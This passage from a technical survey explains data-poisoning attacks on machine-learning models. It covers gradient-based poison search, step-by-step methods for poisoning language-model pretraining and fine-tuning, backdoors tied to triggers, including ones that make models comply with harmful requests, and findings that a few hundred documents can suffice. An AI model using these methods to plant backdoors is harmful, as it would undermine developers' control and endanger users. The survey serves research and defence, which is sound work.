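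Wang and colleagues compute the semi-derivative of a trained model by solving a smaller problem around the current solution, using a quadratic approximation of the learner's objective and linear approximations of the constraints. Constraints that hold the current solution in place remain equalities, while those it only touches can become slack. Solving the smaller problem shows how the parameters will start to move for a given change in the data. The method requires the gradients of the binding constraints to be independent and the objective to curve upwards in the directions that the constraints leave open.

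In each round, the method finds the existing training point to which the attacker's objective is most sensitive, moves it in the direction that lowers the objective fastest and retrains the model. It adds no points, and it still has the nested problem that the KKT attack removes.

Wang and colleagues tested it on an SVM that predicts lane changes from two features, a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. An SVM fits this framework because its training problem has a constraint for each example, and these constraints cause the kinks that limited Biggio and colleagues to small steps in 2012. The clean model gave the features weights of $-7.64$ and $-13.34$, and the attacker wanted the weights to be equal. The attack made them equal by slightly altering four data points, while an ordinary gradient attack stopped after a few rounds without reaching the goal. The demonstration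 is small, and Wang and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the distance to an attainable target shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round, provided that the attacker's objective is strongly convex in the data and the learner has a unique solution. The first condition is hard to meet. Using the squared distance to the target as the objective does not guarantee it, although they say it does, because the squared distance is convex in the parameters and the parameters need not depend on the data in a convex way. The one-parameter learner with a hundred clean examples is a counterexample, since a search for its attainable slope of $-0.21$ can get stuck at the wrong edge of the budget.

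## How can gradients search over text and other discrete data?

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but text can't change by very small amounts. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and there are no intermediate values between one token and another. Pixels are easier to search because a pixel value can move from 100 to 100.1 and be rounded at the end with little harm. Choosing training examples is also a discrete problem, since each candidate is either in the training set or out of it.

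A vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows more than $10^{1200}$ texts of 256 tokens, which is too many to try. Attackers therefore use relaxations. They replace the discrete choice with a continuous one, follow gradients there, and turn the result back into real text or a real selection of examples.

That last step can raise the loss that the search lowered. A language model's first layer converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a common relaxation feeds the model a weighted average of several tokens' embeddings. Suppose three tokens have the one-number embeddings $-1$, $0.2$ and $1$, and the attacker's loss is the square of the embedding. An equal mix of the first and third tokens has an embedding of 0 and a loss of 0, so the search stops there. No token has that embedding, so the attacker has to pick a real one. Either token in the mix gives a loss of 1, while the second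 token would have given 0.04.

### Mixing tokens

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used mixtures of tokens to poison language models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The goal was to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and tries to make any model trained on the dataset answer the prompt with that response. The secret sequence never appears in the training data, so the poisons have to teach it indirectly.

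For each position $i$ in a poison and each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the search keeps an adjustable score $\Psi_{iv}$. It converts the scores at each position into mixing weights that add up to 1:

$$\pi_{iv} = \frac{\exp\big((\Psi_{iv} + g_{iv})/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\Psi_{iu} + g_{iu})/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $g_{iv}$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Because of the noise, the token with the largest weight varies from draw to draw, just as it would if the attacker sampled real tokens with probabilities set by the scores. A lower temperature brings each mix closer to a single token, which narrows the gap between the relaxed text and real text, but it also makes the gradients less stable. The formula is differentiable in $\Psi$, so the search can proceed as follows:

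1. Train a language model on clean data and compute the gradient of its loss on the secret response, given the secret prompt.
2. Draw mixing weights for every position in a poison and feed the model the matching averages of embeddings.
3. Compute the poison's own training gradient and the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient from step 1.
4. Adjust the scores to raise the cosine, then repeat steps 2 and 3, for 200 rounds in all.
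5. Sample a real token for each position and insert the text at random places in the training data.

The search uses the same gradient-matching objective for text as for images, so it again needs no retraining. It adjusts about 12.6 million scores for a single 256-token poison.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested the poisons on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each victim from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens, with different starting parameters from the attacker's model. Poisons made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. To look for the secret, the owner gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's most likely next tokens. If the model was not trained on the poisons, a random token has a 20 in 49,136 chance, or 0.04%, of being among the top 20. The owner can therefore calculate exactly how likely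 a given result would be without poisoning.

When poisons made up 0.003% of the tokens (about 150,000 of 5 billion), the test on the 360-million-parameter model gave a probability as low as $10^{-14}$. On the largest model, with four secret responses of five tokens each, the probability was about $10^{-55}$. A cruder method, which scattered pairs of prompt and response tokens through random text, reached only 0.0016 on that model. The poisons did not clearly affect the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

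These tiny probabilities show that the poisons had an effect, but not that the effect was large. With four one-token responses, the probability falls to $3 \times 10^{-14}$ even if all four only just make the top 20. A token in twentieth place would rarely appear in the model's ordinary output. The secret prompt was also a string of random tokens, chosen so that nothing in the clean data would interfere with it. An attacker who wanted to change the answer to an ordinary question would have to outweigh whatever the model learns about it from the clean data.

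The poisons transferred between models of different sizes. Against the smallest victim, poisons computed on a model of the same size gave a probability of 0.0008, while poisons computed on the largest model gave $3 \times 10^{-11}$. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test transfer to a model with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

The texts were also easy to detect because the objective does not reward readable language. A standard quality classifier rated every poison as low quality, so a victim who filters web text in the usual way could have removed them all before training.

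### Example weights as rewards

An attacker can produce readable text by having a language model write it. The text is still discrete, but the model's parameters are continuous, so the attacker can adjust them with gradients as long as there is some way to tell which texts helped the attack.

The weight of each text in the training loss provides that information. Dataset Policy Gradient, the method in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trains a target model on the generator's texts with every weight $u_i$ equal to 1. It then differentiates through that training to get a reward for each text $x_i$:

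$$r_i = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}.$$

A positive reward means that giving the text slightly more weight would have lowered the attacker's objective $F$. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ writes the text $x$, the basic update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i).$$

This is a standard update from reinforcement learning, which makes texts with positive rewards more likely and texts with negative rewards less likely. Suppose a generator can write only two texts, A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B otherwise, and starts at $\theta = 0$, where both are equally likely. The search differentiates each text's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ rather than the text itself, and the derivative is $0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. If the generator writes each text once and the rewards are $0.2$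 for A and $-0.1$ for B, a step of size 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.15 and the probability of A to 53.7%.

An attacker could also train a model on all the texts and use the model's final score as the reward, but each training run would then produce a single number for the whole dataset, rather than the one per text that comes from differentiating with respect to the weights.

In one experiment, researchers trained a generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training on the paraphrases would write a QR code into GPT-2's weights. The target was a 21-by-21 square of numbers in the output weights, which convert the model's internal signals into a score for each token. The color of each cell in the code specified whether one number should rise or fall during training. The researchers updated the generator 200 times. For each update, it wrote 98,304 paraphrases, GPT-2 trained on them for 96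 steps, and the derivative through those steps determined each paraphrase's reward. By the end, the signs of the weight changes formed a QR code that a phone could scan.

The result shows that ordinary-looking text can control at least the direction in which hundreds of chosen parameters change at once. But the researchers ran the experiment only once and did not separately validate the generator on new articles while it trained. The code is also visible only by comparing the trained weights with the originals. Because the generator wrote all the text in this stage of training, the experiment doesn't show how much control an attacker would have with 1% of the text.

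The researchers compared ways of computing the rewards in a smaller version of the experiment, with a picture of the number 67 in a patch of 42 weights. The only perfect picture came from differentiating through all 96 training steps with Adam as the target model's optimiser, and it took a second attempt with different articles. Rewards computed through one or eight steps worked less well. With SGD instead of Adam, the method failed, even after the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates.

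Part of the reason may be that changing a text's weight affects the parameters differently under SGD and Adam. After one SGD step, the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to a text's weight is the step size times the dot product of the text's gradient and the attacker's gradient. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradients. Changing a text's weight therefore also changes the divisor, which adds terms to the derivative that the dot product leaves out.

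SGD partly worked in another experiment, which aimed to make Llama 3.2, a small open language model, better at predicting text in other languages. The generator received English articles and no instruction to translate. With Adam in the inner loop, it learned to write its paraphrases in the target language, while the alternatives did so only in rare cases where they repeated a few words. Training Llama on 10 million tokens from the Adam-based generator lowered its perplexity on Spanish text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, from 204 to 31. The same amount of text from the SGD-based generator lowered it to 54, while text from the untuned generator raised it to 218. The SGD rewards therefore contained useful information, though less than the Adam rewards.

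A theorem in the paper explains why the rewards should work. Doubling a text's weight is not quite the same as writing it twice as often. Both have the same average effect on the training gradient, but they make it vary by different amounts from batch to batch. The theorem bounds the resulting error in the generator's gradient by a constant times

$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T},$$

where $\eta$ is the target model's step size, $B$ the batch size and $T$ the number of training steps. Larger batches shrink only the first term. The second shrinks only if $\eta T$ does, which means training the target model less.

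The theorem also assumes that the target model trains with SGD on a smooth, convex loss whose gradients are bounded and vary between examples in every direction. The generator's probabilities and the attacker's objective must change smoothly too. The theorem does not cover the successful experiments, because they used Adam and GPT-2's loss is not convex.

### Editing the most influential examples

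An attacker can also use influence functions to choose which existing examples to edit. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) extended Koh and Liang's 2017 attack to larger models by replacing the exact inverse Hessian with EK-FAC, a refinement of KFAC. The attacker ranks the training set using the derivative with respect to each example's weight, and picks the 100 examples whose influence on the goal is most negative. The attacker then uses the derivative with respect to the contents of those examples to decide how to change them.

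Rosser and colleagues attacked a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by editing 100 of the 45,000 training images, with changes they describe as imperceptible. For each of 200 test images, they tried to make the network choose each of the ten classes in turn. The probability of the desired class rose in all 2,000 attempts, by an average of 23 percentage points. The network chose that class in 37% of attempts, up from 10% before the attack. In that initial 10%, the desired class was already the network's answer. Of the other 1,800 attempts, 547 (30%) succeeded.

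The victim in these experiments was very close to the attacker's model, because it started from the attacker's network after nine epochs of clean training and trained for only one more epoch on the edited data. The effect generally shrank when the victim repeated more of the training. Transfer between two architectures was weak and inconsistent, even though the reported figures are the best of three test images for each pair of classes. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the gradients found useful directions. However, adding 100 mislabelled copies of the test image generally worked better than editing 100 images.

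The attack had much less effect on language models. One experiment used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It was trained on Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The attacker tried to make the model apply the wrong shift. In an example with a 29-letter alphabet, the attack made the desired shift more likely, but the model still gave the correct shift a high probability. The attack edited the embeddings directly, so no real text could produce the edited data. Across all pairs of shifts, the attack mainly strengthened tendencies that the model already had.

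For a more realistic test, Rosser and colleagues trained an 8-million-parameter language model on 2.1 million short children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal's name in place of another. Like Bouaziz and colleagues, they represented each position in a text as a distribution over the vocabulary. They limited how spread out each distribution could be, and chose the most probable token at the end of the search. Of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps, the search edited 100, changing about 19 tokens in each edited story, or roughly a tenth of its text. Across 90 pairs of animals, the probability of the desired name rose more than the probabilities of other animals' names, but the desired name became more probable than the original at only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

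In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the attack reliably changes behaviour only in vision models. Rosser and colleagues agree in their discussion of limitations and add that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or later training. Luo and colleagues also say that the effects on language models fade with longer training, but Rosser and colleagues measured that fading on CIFAR-10, an image dataset.

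Luo and colleagues found that influence scores can still be useful for choosing which texts to edit. They fine-tuned four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tried to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of the 2.5% of examples with the most helpful scores, or deleting those with the most harmful ones, had unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. Changing them to decline made the models decline more often, and changing them to give answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were considerably larger than those from rewriting random examples.

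This result is odd because an influence score is by definition a prediction about the effect of changing a training example's weight, yet here it failed at that task and succeeded at another. Perhaps the scores identify questions closely related to the behaviour, and a new response to such a question has more effect than extra weight on the old response. The rewriting also used prepared responses instead of gradients, and these openly demonstrated the behaviour the researchers wanted, so a victim who read the data would be more likely to notice them than Infusion's altered pixels.

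### Why the best poisons may not make the best set

Ranking examples by influence treats the effect of a set as the sum of its members' effects. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) show that this can go badly wrong in backdoor attacks on language models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on clean data plus a small number of poisons that paired a trigger with an unwanted behaviour. They varied only which examples from a pool of candidates became the poisons, keeping the clean data, the trigger, the behaviour and the number of poisons fixed. Across three such settings, the attack's success rate on new inputs ranged from 3% to 80%.

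Muhamed and colleagues divide the error of one-by-one scoring into two parts. The first, precision loss, is error in the individual scores. For example, an influence function uses an approximate Hessian to extrapolate from one trained model, so its estimate for a single example can be wrong. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that two leading attribution methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisons that caused it. Better estimates would reduce precision loss.

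Additivity loss remains even when every individual score is exact. Muhamed and colleagues break down the success of a set $S$ of poisons into contributions from single examples, pairs and larger groups:

$$R(S) = R_0 + \sum_{i\in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} b_{ij} + \dots$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate without poisons, $a_i$ is the effect of example $i$ alone, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having $i$ and $j$ together. One-by-one scoring keeps only the $a_i$, so it leaves out redundancy ($b_{ij} < 0$), where two examples together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, and complementarity ($b_{ij} > 0$), where they achieve more.

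The first two poisons of the greedy attack on the three-point regression are redundant because they are identical. The first lowered the slope from 1 to $1/7$, a drop of 0.857. Adding the individual scores gives a predicted drop of 1.714 for the pair, but the actual drop was 1.5, to a slope of $-1/2$. The interaction $b_{12}$ is $-0.214$, and all of the error is additivity loss because the individual scores are exact. If the attacker wants a flat line, the second poison is counterproductive because it leaves the slope further from zero than the first poison did alone.

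In the language-model experiments, too, pushing an additive score too far could reduce the attack's real success. A common remedy is to penalise examples that resemble those already chosen. This avoids near-duplicates but does little to find examples that strengthen each other. Retraining after each choice, as in Suya and colleagues' greedy attack, accounts for redundancy with the poisons already in the set, but it can still miss a pair of poisons that are strong only in combination.

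Measuring every interaction is impractical. A pool of 900 candidates has 404,550 pairs, and about $10^{21}$ possible sets of nine. Muhamed and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the success of a whole set from its text. Their method, SAILS, works as follows:

1. Choose some sets of poisons at random, fine-tune the victim model on each, and measure the attack's success.
2. Train a small language model, the scorer, to predict these results from the combined text of each set.
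3. Generate a large number of new candidate sets and score them all.
4. Fine-tune the victim model on a short list, made up mostly of the highest-scoring sets with a few random ones, and measure the attack's success.
5. Add the new results to the scorer's training data, retrain it, and repeat from step 3 until the budget of fine-tuning runs is gone.
6. Return the set with the highest measured success.

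The scorer only has to get one strong set onto the short list. Suppose the best candidate set has a true success rate of 80% but a score of 70%, which is too low for the short list of highest-scoring sets. Every set on that list then has a score of at least 70%. If the scorer overestimates one of them by no more than 5 points, that set succeeds at least 65% of the time, so the attacker loses at most 15 points. Muhamed and colleagues prove the general form of this bound. The loss is measured against the best set generated in step 3, which may not be the best possible set.

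Generating more candidates can also make the results worse if the short list stays the same length, because sets with badly overestimated scores can displace good ones. Step 5 counters this by training the scorer on the sets it rated too highly.

SAILS raised success on new inputs by an average of 30 percentage points over the strongest influence-based methods. A scorer trained on small fine-tuning runs also worked for full-scale ones. The method doesn't need gradients from the victim model, and it worked on Kimi-K2.5, which the researchers could fine-tune only through an online service. But it needs a few hundred fine-tuning runs, whereas an influence function can rank the whole pool using one trained model.

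Adding up individual effects approximated the combined effect very well in Quirke and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment with GPT-2, where the derivatives lost little precision and the removed data were ordinary text. But backdoor poisons all teach the same behaviour, so their effects are more likely to overlap.

Evaluations of backdoor attacks usually fix the number of poisons and pick them at random. The spread from 3% to 80% means the measured success rate can be far below what an attacker could achieve with the same number of poisons.

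## What do the attacks show about how fragile learners are?

A small change to a training set can mean rewriting a few examples at will, altering every example slightly, or removing a few examples. A learner can withstand one of these changes and fail under another. For the one-parameter learner with a hundred clean examples, adding one example with $x = 10$ and label $-10$ takes the slope from 1 to 0. An attacker who can move every label by up to 0.1 can lower the slope only to 0.9. Removing examples has no effect, because the rest still fit a slope of exactly 1.

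### Rewriting a few images

Most published success rates for attacks on image classifiers come from experiments designed by the attacks' inventors. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the original tests of four attacks and then changed one condition at a time. In the original conditions, the attacks succeeded 69–92% of the time, with feature collision at 92% and the 2019 attack that surrounds the target with several poisons at 88%. When the victim trained with SGD and augmented its data, as most victims would, those two rates fell to 51% and 19%.

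Other changes weakened the attacks just as much. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time if the target photograph was mirrored, and three of the four attacks fell below 20% success when the victim used a different architecture. The original tests had also favoured the attacker in less obvious ways. In several of them, the victim fine-tuned on images already used in its pretraining, and some "clean-label" poisons were so distorted that a cat was no longer recognisable.

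Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran the attacks under the same rules, with random targets, 1% of the images poisoned and a maximum change of 8 per colour value. The table gives some of the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Frozen features the attacker knows | Frozen features of other networks | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Surrounding the target (2019) | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
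| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

These figures show that a poison computed for one training procedure can work very poorly under another. They are weaker evidence that the learners are robust, because most of the attacks were not designed for networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching, which was designed for such networks, succeeded about ten times as often as any other attack in that column.

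The benchmark also casts doubt on the usual practice of stating the budget as a percentage of the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed with no consistent trend, so the same percentage can describe attacks of quite different strength.

### A near-constant number of documents

For language models, the number of poisons can matter far more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The poisons were meant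 to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the backdoor work at every model size they tested, but 100 were not. For the model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and the rise exceeded 200 in all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents.

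These poisons paired the trigger with random tokens and were made without gradient search. So 250 is an upper limit on the number this backdoor needs, and a gradient search might find a smaller set that works. Muhamed and colleagues' results ranged from 3% to 80% across poison sets of equal size, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

A million clean examples offer no more protection than a hundred if none of them constrains the parameter that the poison changes. Suppose the one-parameter learner has a second input, $\tau$, which is 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so that it predicts $wx + v\tau$. Every clean example has $\tau = 0$ and $y = x$, so the clean data don't constrain $v$. The attacker adds one poison with $x = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and label $-10$. The parameters $w = 1$ and $v = -11$ now fit all the data perfectly, however many clean examples there are.

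Flattening the slope on ordinary inputs is harder. With poisons at $x = 1$, label $-10$ and no trigger, the slope reaches zero only when there is one poison for every ten clean examples, so the attacker needs 10 poisons for a hundred clean examples and 100,000 for a million.

With SGD, however, $v$ moves only when a batch contains a poison, and each move is limited. Something similar may happen in language models. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisons into the same batches, the model had to be trained on more of them before the backdoor worked. They suspect the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data.

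*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning does depend on such details. At a batch size of 128, a backdoor that made a model switch to German needed about 500, and this minimum appeared to change with the batch size. Adding clean examples to those 500 weakened the backdoor once the average batch held less than one poisoned example, but a backdoor trained with 1,500 still worked when mixed with 400,000 clean examples.

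More complicated behaviour may need far more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model that would later act as an agent. With 2,500 poisoned documents in one run and 50,000 in another, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training (the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant), even though a prompt counted as a success if just one of 32 attempts worked. When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts. Each setting had only one training run, but the result is a good reason not to treat 250 documents as a general constant.

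Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoor would survive post-training, but they found that further clean training slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's output language.

A backdoor can also return after it seems to be gone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Training on clean human preferences then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

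In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, an attacker who poisoned both stages reached a success rate close to 100% with 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs poisoned. Poisoning only the preference pairs took 2% of them to reach a similar rate. A developer who tested each stage separately would therefore have underestimated the risk.

### Why overall accuracy is harder to damage

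Backdoors and targeted attacks exploit inputs about which the clean data give little information, whereas an indiscriminate attack has to overturn what the model learns from thousands of clean examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a second, purely mathematical reason for the difference.

Let $\epsilon$ be the share of the training data that is poisoned, and let $L_C$ and $L_P$ be the average losses on clean and poisoned data. Training minimises

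$$(1-\epsilon)\,L_C(w) + \epsilon\,L_P(w).$$

Suppose the clean optimum $w_0$ is unique nearby and the loss curves upwards there in every direction, with Hessian $H$. Implicit differentiation gives the shift in the parameters:

$$w_\epsilon - w_0 \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}g, \qquad g = \nabla L_P(w_0).$$

The shift is proportional to $\epsilon$. But the gradient of the clean loss is zero at $w_0$, so the clean loss rises only with the square of the shift:

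$$L_C(w_\epsilon) - L_C(w_0) \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

The loss on a single target $F$ usually has a nonzero gradient at $w_0$, so it changes by about $-\epsilon\,\nabla F(w_0)^\top H^{-1}g$. Cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the effect on the target to a tenth but reduces the average damage to a hundredth. With a very small budget, an attacker therefore has much more effect by targeting one prediction than by trying to raise the average loss.

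The argument applies to loss, not accuracy, which changes only when examples cross a decision boundary. It also requires the trained model to be at a minimum of the loss on the evaluation data. Otherwise, the average damage also has a term proportional to $\epsilon$.

In experiments, changing one chosen prediction also took a smaller share of poisoned data than lowering overall accuracy. Gradient matching changed a chosen ImageNet prediction 80% of the time by poisoning 0.05% of the images. The 2025 attack that lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 14 points used 2.5% and also controlled the labels. For two-class logistic regression, the reachability threshold is likewise a ratio of poisons to clean examples, so the number of poisons has to grow with the dataset.

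Real language models do not follow the square law exactly. Halder and colleagues corrupted part of the pretraining text at random and compared each model with a matching one trained on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, $C\epsilon^a$, whose exponent $a$ was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. They prove that a smooth problem of the kind above can't produce such an exponent.

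Their explanation is that some of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. If the learner clips extreme values to reduce the effect of poison, a low limit discards useful information, while a high one gives each poisoned example more influence. The best limit depends on how much poison there is, which produces fractional exponents.

The exponents can be derived exactly in a simplified regression model. The chance that a clean value exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more extreme values. The excess loss scales as $\epsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, and as $\epsilon^{2-2/q}$ if examples far outnumber parameters. For $q = 2$ the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the amount of poison, $\epsilon$, by a factor of 100 reduces the excess loss by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

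The difference comes from how many clean examples help determine each parameter. A single poisoned example can dominate a parameter that depends on only a few clean ones, and a lower poison rate only makes this rarer. When a parameter depends on many clean examples, they dilute the effect of every poisoned one.

The theory is exact only for this simplified model. Halder and colleagues say that its connection to language models rests on unproven assumptions, and that very small poison rates still need careful experiments. Their corruption was also random and heavier than in backdoor studies, so the measured power law describes ordinary contamination better than it describes a worst-case edit.

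### Altering every example slightly

A change too faint to see can give a network a much stronger signal than the image itself, because small changes add up across pixels. If the attacker moves each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 of its range, up or down according to a fixed random pattern, then the output of a detector that adds the values the pattern raises and subtracts those it lowers changes by $3{,}072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$. On an ordinary image with pixel values typically 0.25 from their mean, the same detector gives a result of around 14.

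*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) used this to keep people's images from being exploited for training. The perturbations solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_i \ell(w;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i),$$

with a pixel limit on each $\delta_i$. The perturbations become shortcuts, so the network fails on clean images that lack them. The perturbation can be different for each image or shared by a whole class.

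Raising the loss works even better, provided the attacker does so on a fixed model. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on clean data, froze its parameters at $w^*$, and added a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each image $x_i$ to maximise the loss $\ell(w^*; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$. This is the standard way to make an adversarial example, and it requires no bilevel search. The images kept their original labels, and the victims trained new networks on them from scratch.

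| Training images for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| Unlearnable examples | 19.85% |
| Adversarial examples | 6.25% |

All the perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. With ten classes, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network had learned something systematically wrong. On ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues steered each image towards a particular wrong class, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%.

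Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the features that the perturbation adds. A perturbed photograph of a dog may contain faint patterns that the frozen network associates with cats, while its label is still "dog". The victim learns to associate cat features with the label "dog" and then misclassifies real cats. The training set is in effect mislabelled, although the labels look correct to a person. To test this explanation, they gave each perturbed image the label that the frozen network assigned to it. Models trained on these relabelled images did almost as well as models trained on clean ones.

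Like unlearnable examples, these poisons work only if they reach nearly all the data. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned only part of a dataset, the model did about as well as if it had been trained on the clean part alone. The poisoned images were useless for training, but they did little to stop the model from learning from the clean ones. The method could therefore work for a company that alters every user photograph it publishes, but it offers little to an outsider who contributes 1% of a dataset.

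The victim can also change how it trains. Adversarial training perturbs each image afresh during training to raise the loss and trains the network to classify it correctly anyway, which makes the network less sensitive to faint patterns. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training breaks the original protection, and proposes perturbations that minimise the adversarial training loss instead.

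### Removing a few examples

Removal is the most restricted of the three edits, because the attacker can't introduce anything new, but it can still change a conclusion. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) developed a measure of this for statistical studies in economics. The measure is the largest change in a result that dropping at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the data could cause. A researcher can also look for the smallest fraction whose removal would reverse the result's sign or its statistical significance.

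Trying every subset is impractical. There are about a billion ways to drop 4 observations from 400, so trying them all would take 33 years at one second per analysis. Broderick and colleagues instead approximate the effect of dropping a set by adding up its members' influence scores. To raise the result as far as possible, the analyst drops the observations with the most negative influence, then repeats the analysis once without them to get their exact effect. If the conclusion reverses, it is certainly fragile, however poor the approximation, but if it doesn't, some other subset might still reverse it. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the measure to gene studies, adds that the approximation is best for small subsets, which are the ones of interest.

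In a study of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, dropping one observation changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a randomised study in Oregon of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme, dropping less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results that Broderick and colleagues examined withstood the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

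A large sample doesn't prevent this. Suppose a researcher estimates the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The top 1% of observations lie on average $2.67\sigma$ above the mean, so dropping them lowers the estimate by about $0.027\sigma$, whether there are a thousand observations or a million. With a million, the standard error is $0.001\sigma$, so an estimate of $0.02\sigma$ would be 20 standard errors above zero, but dropping the top 1% would make it negative.

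Standard errors measure how much an estimate varies between random samples, and they shrink as the sample grows. An estimate's sensitivity to removing observations depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual observations, and a larger sample does not reduce that noise. An estimate can therefore be sensitive even when the model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers.

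### Data compared with gradients

A stronger attacker would tamper with the training gradients directly. This is possible in federated learning, where users keep their data and send a server gradients computed from it. A malicious user can send any vector, even one that no dataset would produce.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that this extra freedom can give an attacker no advantage. In their setting, each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$, and a penalty ties it to a shared model $\rho$. If an attacker can steer $\rho$ to a target by sending false gradients that converge over time, then some dataset can bring $\rho$ as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the converse also holds.

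The proof uses the attacker's personal model, $\theta_n$. Once the false gradients have settled, some value of $\theta_n$ would have the same effect on $\rho$. The attacker fabricates enough data fitting that value for training to learn it.

The last step assumes what Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC\* learning, meaning that a user who provides enough honest data recovers the model they prefer, whatever others provide. The theorem also assumes convex losses, a constant step size and one of three penalties. It doesn't limit how much data the attacker can provide, so it doesn't show that controlling 1% of the data is as powerful as controlling 1% of the gradients.

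The penalty affects both attacks alike. A user's pull on the shared model grows without limit as $\theta_n$ moves away from $\rho$ under the penalty $\lambda\|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$, but never exceeds $\lambda$ under $\lambda\|\rho - \theta_n\|$. In the experiments, a smoothed version of the second penalty stopped the attacker from manipulating the shared model at will.

The theorem does not cover neural networks. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whether data could imitate harmful gradients in neural networks too. At each training step on CIFAR-10, their attacker uses the current parameters to compute a harmful gradient, then searches for images and labels whose gradient resembles it. The attacker adds these to the batch without seeing the clean images in it. In some settings, poisons making up only 1% of the data reduced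 a network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

That is far more damage than any fixed set of poisons in the bilevel attacks has done at a similar budget. The main difference is that this attacker watches training and makes new poisons at every step, while an attacker who edits a dataset must choose one edit before training starts. The result shows that individual data points can cause very harmful updates to a network, but not that one fixed dataset can keep causing them throughout a run.

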